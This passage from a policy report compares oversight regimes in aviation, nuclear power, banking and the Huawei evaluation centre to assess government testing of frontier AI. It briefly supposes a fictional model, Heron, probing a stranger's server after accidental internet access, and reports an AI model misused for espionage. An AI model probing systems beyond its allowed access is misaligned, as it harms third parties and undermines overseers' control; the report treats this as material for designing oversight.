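Responsible Care was mainly a set of promises about conduct, so it is a less direct precedent for sharing information with government than the other four. Its most useful lesson is that King and Lenox could check the promises only because a 1986 law forced both members and non-members to report their toxic releases. No comparable public record exists for frontier AI, so nobody could do the same study of the companies that signed the White House Accord.

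### Confidential aviation reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has taken reports since 1976. Its analysts remove anything that identifies whoever filed the report, and they warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards.

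Someone who reports a mistake within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension for it. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still order an airline to repair a fault that a report reveals, because the protection covers only the person who reported it.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have sent NASA around two million safety reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. They have a personal reason to report. If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake in some other way, the pilot may lose their licence unless they reported it to NASA. This incentive depends on enforcement, because pilots would have little need for immunity if the FAA never punished anyone.

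Good reporting does not guarantee that officials will act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found years of close encounters there in voluntary reports and FAA data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial aeroplanes had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The government had received these warnings but had not put them together in time.

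### What kept participants sharing

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| | Demand from buyers or insurers | Protection for those who disclose | Threat behind the request | Participants | Could the recipient use it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | Probably, from food companies | A credential useful in court | Seizure or prosecution | Few | Yes, though mostly from summaries | Lasted |
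| Cryptography | None | A right of appeal | Secrecy orders and export law | A few dozen | Yes | Worked, then faded |
| Cyber threats | Little | Strong in law, but now uncertain | Weak until 2022 | 304 at the peak | In part | Came to depend on one supplier |
| Responsible Care | Some | Little | Strong after Bhopal, then weaker | Well over 100 firms | No effective sanctions | High membership, mixed results |
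| Aviation | None for individual reports | Strong | Loss of a licence | Hundreds of thousands | Usually | Lasted |

Having few participants helped in crops and cryptography, but aviation reporting worked without it, so it cannot be essential. Protecting participants was not enough in the cyber case. In the two arrangements that lasted, those for crops and aviation, an ordinary participant is worse off for holding back, even if nobody else notices. A crop developer that skips the consultation risks selling an illegal product, and a pilot who stays silent gives up protection against suspension. By contrast, a company that took threat data from CISA and gave none lost nothing.

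The table cannot show which condition was responsible for the outcomes, because five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and five cases cover at most five of them. The cases are also unusually well documented. Arrangements that collapsed quietly may have left no records, and a different choice of five cases could suggest different lessons.

High participation is particularly hard to interpret. Nearly all crop developers consulted FDA, but they may have done so because they trusted it or because they feared its enforcement powers. If fear mattered more, a government that copied the voluntary programme without the power to seize food would get much less cooperation. A clean record also does not rule out rare disasters. Even if none of the 184 crops had caused serious harm, the true risk could be as high as 1.6 per cent per product (95 per cent confidence). People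 might accept that risk for a soybean with altered oil, but not for an AI model that could help someone make a virus.

### How frontier AI compares

Perhaps a dozen companies train frontier AI models, few enough for a handful of officials to know them all, as the NSA once knew the cryptographers. But open-weight developers are only months behind, and many of them are Chinese companies with no relationship to CAISI. The NSA's worry that a blockbuster would slip through therefore applies even more to AI.

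The threat is also real. The EU can fine a developer that refuses access, and American officials showed in June 2026 that they could take a model off the market within hours. But the American threat is unpredictable. Calgene could find out which substances needed FDA approval, but a developer cannot read the classified threshold for a covered frontier model or know when officials will use export controls.

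Government testers can use what they receive, but they are in a weaker position than the NSA was in 1982, when it probably knew more about codes than the people whose papers it read. AI developers know far more than officials about how a model behaves in use. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's model for 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign in 2025. Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring, and the government might not have learned of the method otherwise.

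Buyers other than the government do not yet demand that developers participate. They would have trouble doing so, because CAISI's agreements do not produce anything like the FDA's record of a completed consultation. A bank that wanted to buy only tested models would have to take the developer's word. CAISI could issue a short letter confirming that it had tested a particular version, without saying that the model was safe. Insurers could then charge less to cover models that had one. CAISI would have to make the letter available to small and open-weight developers too.

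Protection for those who disclose is the condition most obviously missing. Executive Order 14409 provides for confidentiality but gives developers no right to enforce it. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June. Pilots distrusted the same kind of arrangement in 1975, until NASA, which had no power over their licences, took over the reports. A law could bring CAISI closer to NASA's position by barring the department from using voluntary test results to penalise developers, while still letting officials order fixes for specific dangers.

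Sectors also differ in how much participants lose by sharing. A crop takes years of field trials, so its developer can consult FDA along the way without losing much time. Most cryptographers lost nothing by sharing. A frontier developer that reports an alarming result just before release may lose much of its lead over competitors. Voluntary sharing is therefore more likely to last for software flaws and signs of attack, because developers lose little by disclosing them and sharing helps them protect their own systems. Daniel would like the 2015 law to cover some of this explicitly, including attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers.

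The aviation system takes reports from individuals, a source that AI agreements have mostly neglected. Individuals may be willing to admit what their employer would prefer to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer at Larch, the fictional developer, accidentally gives the model Heron internet access during a test, and Heron probes a stranger's server before she disconnects the model. Larch may decide that the incident is too small or too embarrassing to mention. A confidential channel run by a body with no power to punish her or Larch would let her report it anyway. If engineers at two other companies had reported the same mistake, analysts could warn the whole industry.

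## What other sectors show about compelled and standing access

In nuclear power, banking, aviation and telecoms, outsiders have had deep and continuing access to companies' work, usually by law. Inspectors with a right of entry do not have to rely on engineers to report mistakes. But they may still miss a danger, see it without understanding it, or understand it but not act in time. Official inquiries have recorded examples of each failure in far more detail than anyone has yet published about government testing of AI.

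### Nuclear inspectors and the industry's own ratings

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made much the same mistake, but nobody had passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island.

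The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants shortly before the Three Mile Island accident and expanded the programme afterwards. Two inspectors usually work full time at each site. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as the plant's own employees and forbid staff from announcing an inspector's arrival. Inspectors can walk into the control room at night, read maintenance records and watch repairs. They stay at a site for at most seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. The NRC itself can fine an operator or shut down a reactor.

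The industry added its own inspectors in December 1979, when it founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. About every two years, a team that includes experts from other plants spends around two weeks at each site, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but INPO tells the industry's chief executives about them at a private annual meeting, so the head of a company with a poor plant has to face other chief executives.

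Nuclear operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The mutual company that insures American reactors against damage requires its members to belong to INPO and charges lower premiums to those with good ratings. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators also share the cost of a serious accident at any commercial plant, and each can owe more than $150 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others work.

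Peer pressure was not always enough to change how a nuclear plant was run. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years during the 1980s, but the plant's managers did little and INPO had no power to close it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the two most senior executives soon left.

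The combination seems to have worked well. Sudden automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

A regulator with inspectors on site can still miss a serious danger, delay acting on it or be misled by the company. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving roughly a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. Two years earlier the resident inspectors had access to a plant report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but did not recognise what the deposits meant. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency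 let it run until February. Its inspector general later found that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision. The owner also admitted that employees had misled the NRC, and paid $28 million.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have continuous access to large banks. The Federal Reserve says they meet regularly with managers, review internal risk reports and compare each bank with others. A bank cannot refuse this access, and most of what examiners learn stays confidential.

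Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, according to the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley*. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of the bank, along with more than two dozen documents that would normally stay secret.

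The review concluded that the bank's managers had failed to manage their risks, and that examiners had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The table draws on the review's accounts of individual risks, including the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* and *Additional Topics*.

| Date | What examiners or their colleagues knew | What examiners did |
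|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Risk management was not keeping up with the bank's growth | Kept rating its management "satisfactory" |
| Late 2021 | Plans for a sudden loss of deposits were weak | Issued six findings, but put off the annual rating to gather more evidence |
| Late 2021 | The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk | Issued no finding on interest rates for about a year |
| May 2022 | The board, risk managers and internal auditors were all inadequate | Issued three urgent findings, with 90 days to respond |
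| June 2022 | Losses on its bonds were among the highest relative to capital | Left its ratings unchanged until August |
| August 2022 | Weaknesses in management were fundamental | Downgraded the bank |
| March 2023 | 31 findings were still open, three times the average for similar banks | The bank failed |

Examiners missed some of the danger in the early years because they considered the bank's access to cash strong and reviewed it only lightly. One person would typically cover deposits, interest rates and investments together. A larger team with more specialists later found basic weaknesses in its first detailed examination.

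Once examiners understood more, several things slowed them down. The bank was profitable, and the new team was reluctant to downgrade it within seven months of a good rating. Staff also told the review that they felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. In 2021, staff told the bank to expect a formal agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the agreement because they thought policymakers would not support it.

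Staffing probably made this worse. Between 2016 and 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent while Federal Reserve supervision staff fell by 3 per cent, so each employee had about 41 per cent more assets to watch (1.37/0.97).

The findings were also badly prioritised. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had not focused them on the risks that sank the bank. The Federal Reserve's list supports this, since only 7 of the 31 open findings concerned deposits and cash or interest rates, while about a dozen concerned computer systems and data. An AI tester could make the same mistake by sending a developer dozens of requests about paperwork and one about a biological weapon without indicating which mattered most.

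Congress had tried to prevent this kind of hesitation with a 1991 law that automatically restricts a bank when its capital falls below set levels. But Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above those levels, largely because the rules did not count most of its losses on bonds, so the restrictions did not take effect.

Banks came under stricter supervision when they reached $100 billion in assets, and senior officials did not want examiners to apply the tougher rules early. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors had neither adapted to Silicon Valley Bank's growth nor managed its move to the stricter regime effectively (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). AI bills that use a threshold of training operations or revenue could likewise mean that testers first work with a developer only after its models have become dangerous.

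### The 737 MAX

In aviation, the FAA often lets selected employees of a manufacturer check on its behalf whether a new aircraft's design meets the rules. It does this because these employees know the aircraft well and the agency could not hire enough engineers to do all the work. The FAA was supposed to delegate routine matters and review new or critical ones itself.

The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for Boeing's 737 MAX in 2013 (about 32 per cent) and 79 of 91 by November 2016 (about 87 per cent), according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

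#### What stayed inside Boeing

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing was not legally required to share the result.

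In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved the plan. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, and hours later it asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

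Employees who act for a regulator still depend on their company for pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees acting for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* (Gates, 2021) reported that 47 FAA staff oversaw 1,500 of these employees, about 32 each.

#### What the FAA knew and did

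The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A manufacturer can therefore follow the certification process and still produce a dangerous aircraft that regulators do not fully understand.

By December 2018, the FAA had estimated in one analysis that, without a repair, the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened three months later.

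#### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The agency must now approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and must also examine novel, safety-critical features before delegating their certification. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The act also protects employees who report problems.

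The FAA says the act also lets it impose greater penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on the people acting for the agency, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Before the crashes, Boeing had paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement over quality and compliance failures, about 0.015 per cent of its gross profits over the preceding years.

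The act also required an independent review, which an expert panel completed in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. The inspectors' careers therefore still partly depended on the company they were inspecting, more than three years after the law passed.

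Even direct observation by the FAA was not always independent. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the effort to return the MAX to service.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain used a standing agreement to examine equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. Huawei opened and paid for an evaluation centre in Oxfordshire in November 2010 so that British experts could inspect its products. The centre's 39 staff needed the same level of security clearance as intelligence officers.

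Officials had much more control over this centre than a developer's customers usually have over its auditor. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, decided which products mattered. The NCSC's head chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. An accounting firm checked the centre's independence every year. The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to affect the whole country, the centre could delay telling Huawei until British networks were protected.

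The inspectors were good at finding faults. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) recorded 42 product evaluations in 2019 and more vulnerabilities than the year before. Many were basic, such as default passwords. The NCSC blamed poor engineering, which any capable attacker could exploit, and did not think that Chinese state interference had caused the vulnerabilities.

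The experts found it harder to confirm that the software they had read was the software running in British networks. To check this, they had to rebuild a product from its source code and compare the result with the version Huawei had delivered. After nine years, they had managed this for eight product builds. Britain's four network operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, and each version needed separate analysis.

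AI testers face a similar problem when a developer keeps changing a model. They could record a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and require the developer to release only that version. But they would also need to check the filters around the model, which the developer may change every week.

Huawei did not always correct the cause of a fault after it was found. Work to replace an outdated operating system took 18 months to begin, and by December 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards. In another case, a repair introduced a new major flaw. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) noted steady progress on individual faults in 2020 but no overall improvement in quality.

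The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as the experts learned more. Its 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. A later report, quoted in Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*, warned of new risks from Huawei's engineering. By 2020 the board could offer "only limited assurance" about the long term.

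That loss of confidence was in one sense a success, because officials had learned and published an unwelcome truth. In July 2020 ministers ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The main reason was that American sanctions were forcing Huawei to use new components, which the NCSC expected to be much harder to check. Only ministers could decide whether Britain should keep buying Huawei's products, though the centre's experts could tell them what was wrong with those products.

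### Which AI proposals are most exposed to each failure

Better access solves only part of the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers see 60 of every 100 serious dangers, understand 70 per cent of those they see, and secure a timely fix for half of those they understand. Then 21 of the 100 dangers would be fixed in time (100 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5). A law that let testers see all 100 would raise this to 35. If their access stayed the same but they secured a timely fix for every danger they understood, it would rise to 42.

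The audits in the White House Accord seem most vulnerable to officials failing to see a problem, because the auditors report to the company's own board. As at Boeing, people inside the company could share an alarming test result without it reaching an official. The FRONTIER Act is better in this respect because its verifiers would also report to officials.

An approval requirement works worst when officials see a danger without understanding it. Airlines and passengers trusted the MAX partly because the FAA had certified it. Hospitals might likewise take fewer precautions with Heron, the fictional developer Larch's model, if officials approved it after tests they misunderstood. An access duty would do less damage in this case, as long as nobody treated completed tests as proof of safety. Under either arrangement, testers need the developer's raw results and enough time to question them.

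The clearest risk of an access duty without further powers is that the developer will fail to act. Under Senator Warner's S.5061, which would create such a duty, Larch could ignore the NSA's guidance. The NSA would therefore be in a weaker position than INPO was at Peach Bottom, because INPO had a regulator's backing.

Legal power is not enough if officials are reluctant to use it, as they were at the Federal Reserve and the FAA, which both had ample authority. The same reluctance could arise in joint work inside the national security system and in an industry body with only a dozen members.

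A statute could reduce this reluctance by setting a deadline for decisions. Once testers reported a serious danger, a named official would have, say, ten days to order a fix, restrict the model, or explain in writing why neither was necessary. A congressional committee could receive the explanation in secret. The official could still make the wrong choice, but could not wait for more evidence while the model stayed on sale.

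### The precedents side by side

The table adds the voluntary schemes from the previous section, along with FINRA and the nuclear weapons laboratories.

| Precedent | What participants share | Can they refuse? | Power to act on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered crops | Summaries of safety tests | Yes | FDA can seize unsafe food | Almost everyone took part, but officials saw little raw data |
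| Cryptography review | Papers before publication | Yes | None in the scheme itself | Worked briefly, then faded |
| Cyber threat sharing | Signs of an attack | Yes | Mainly warnings to others | Came to depend on one supplier |
| Responsible Care | Reports on their own progress | Yes, by leaving the trade association | Almost none at first | High membership, mixed results |
| Confidential aviation reports | Personal accounts of mistakes | Yes | FAA can order repairs | Lasted, though officials missed some warnings |
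| FINRA | Records and inspections | No, if they want to trade | Fines, suspensions and bans | Broad oversight, with major reforms after scandals |
| Weapons laboratories | All work, since the government owns the sites | No | Government can fine or replace the contractor | Kept expertise, but secrecy hid harm |
| INPO | Two-week inspections of each plant | Not in practice | Ratings, premiums and peer pressure | Effective with the NRC behind it |
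| NRC resident inspectors | Daily access to the plant | No | Fines and shutdowns | Good overall, but missed the danger at Davis-Besse |
| Bank examination | Internal reports and regular meetings | No | Downgrades, orders and restrictions | Found many of Silicon Valley Bank's faults but acted late |
| Delegated aircraft certification | Findings by the company's own staff | No | FAA can refuse a certificate or ground aircraft | Vital facts about the MAX did not reach officials |
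| Huawei centre | Products and source code | Yes, at the risk of losing British customers | Advice, and orders for repairs in extreme cases | Found faults but could not cure their cause |

All of the compulsory arrangements went beyond a single inspection before a product went on sale. Nuclear and bank inspectors returned repeatedly, and the FAA could ground an aircraft it had already certified. Proposals for a few weeks of AI testing before release provide much less oversight.

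### Where frontier AI differs

AI changes much faster than reactors or banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed 16 months after examiners issued their six findings on its access to cash. That is more than five times as long as the 93-day lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones in December 2026. The Huawei centre aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years, and a frontier developer might replace its model several times in that period. An AI inspector working at either pace would mostly study models that customers had stopped using.

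The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and every aircraft the order covered stopped flying. Officials can stop a closed AI model in much the same way. Once a model's weights are public, however, officials can't stop everyone who has a copy from running it, so some failures become permanent.

Copying also gives AI testers an advantage over nuclear inspectors, who cannot test a working reactor by repeatedly trying to melt it down. The testers can run a thousand copies of Heron on isolated computers, try to make each one misbehave, and then delete them.

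Standing access would need few inspectors because there are few frontier developers. If perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models, placing two resident inspectors at each would take 24 people, plus specialists to support them. Residents could watch how a developer uses its models internally, which a test before release would largely miss. For example, they might notice in March that Larch's engineers had connected Heron to the internet, months before the government test planned for July. Inspectors would also learn valuable secrets, so developers would want strict limits on where inspectors could work next.

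A small industry is harder to discipline than a large one. The FAA depended heavily on Boeing's engineers and knew that grounding the MAX would disrupt airlines around the world. AI developers also have less reason than nuclear operators to police one another. American electricity companies mostly served different regions when they founded INPO, so they could share what they learned without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and do not have to pay for each other's accidents. Congress could require developers to contribute to a common fund after a catastrophe, as nuclear operators must, although a careful developer might resent paying for a reckless one's accident.

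AI also lacks a settled safety test. Nuclear engineers have agreed limits for temperature and pressure, and bank examiners can calculate a capital ratio, though it is sometimes misleading. A resident inspector at Larch has no equivalent measurement for deciding that Heron is too dangerous to release. Inspectors could begin by checking, for example, whether Larch isolates dangerous tests, limits access to its weights and fixes known faults by an agreed date. INPO similarly rates how well people run a nuclear plant, but it can do so partly because engineers already know a great deal about how reactors fail. An AI developer with excellent procedures could still train a model whose dangers nobody knows how to measure.
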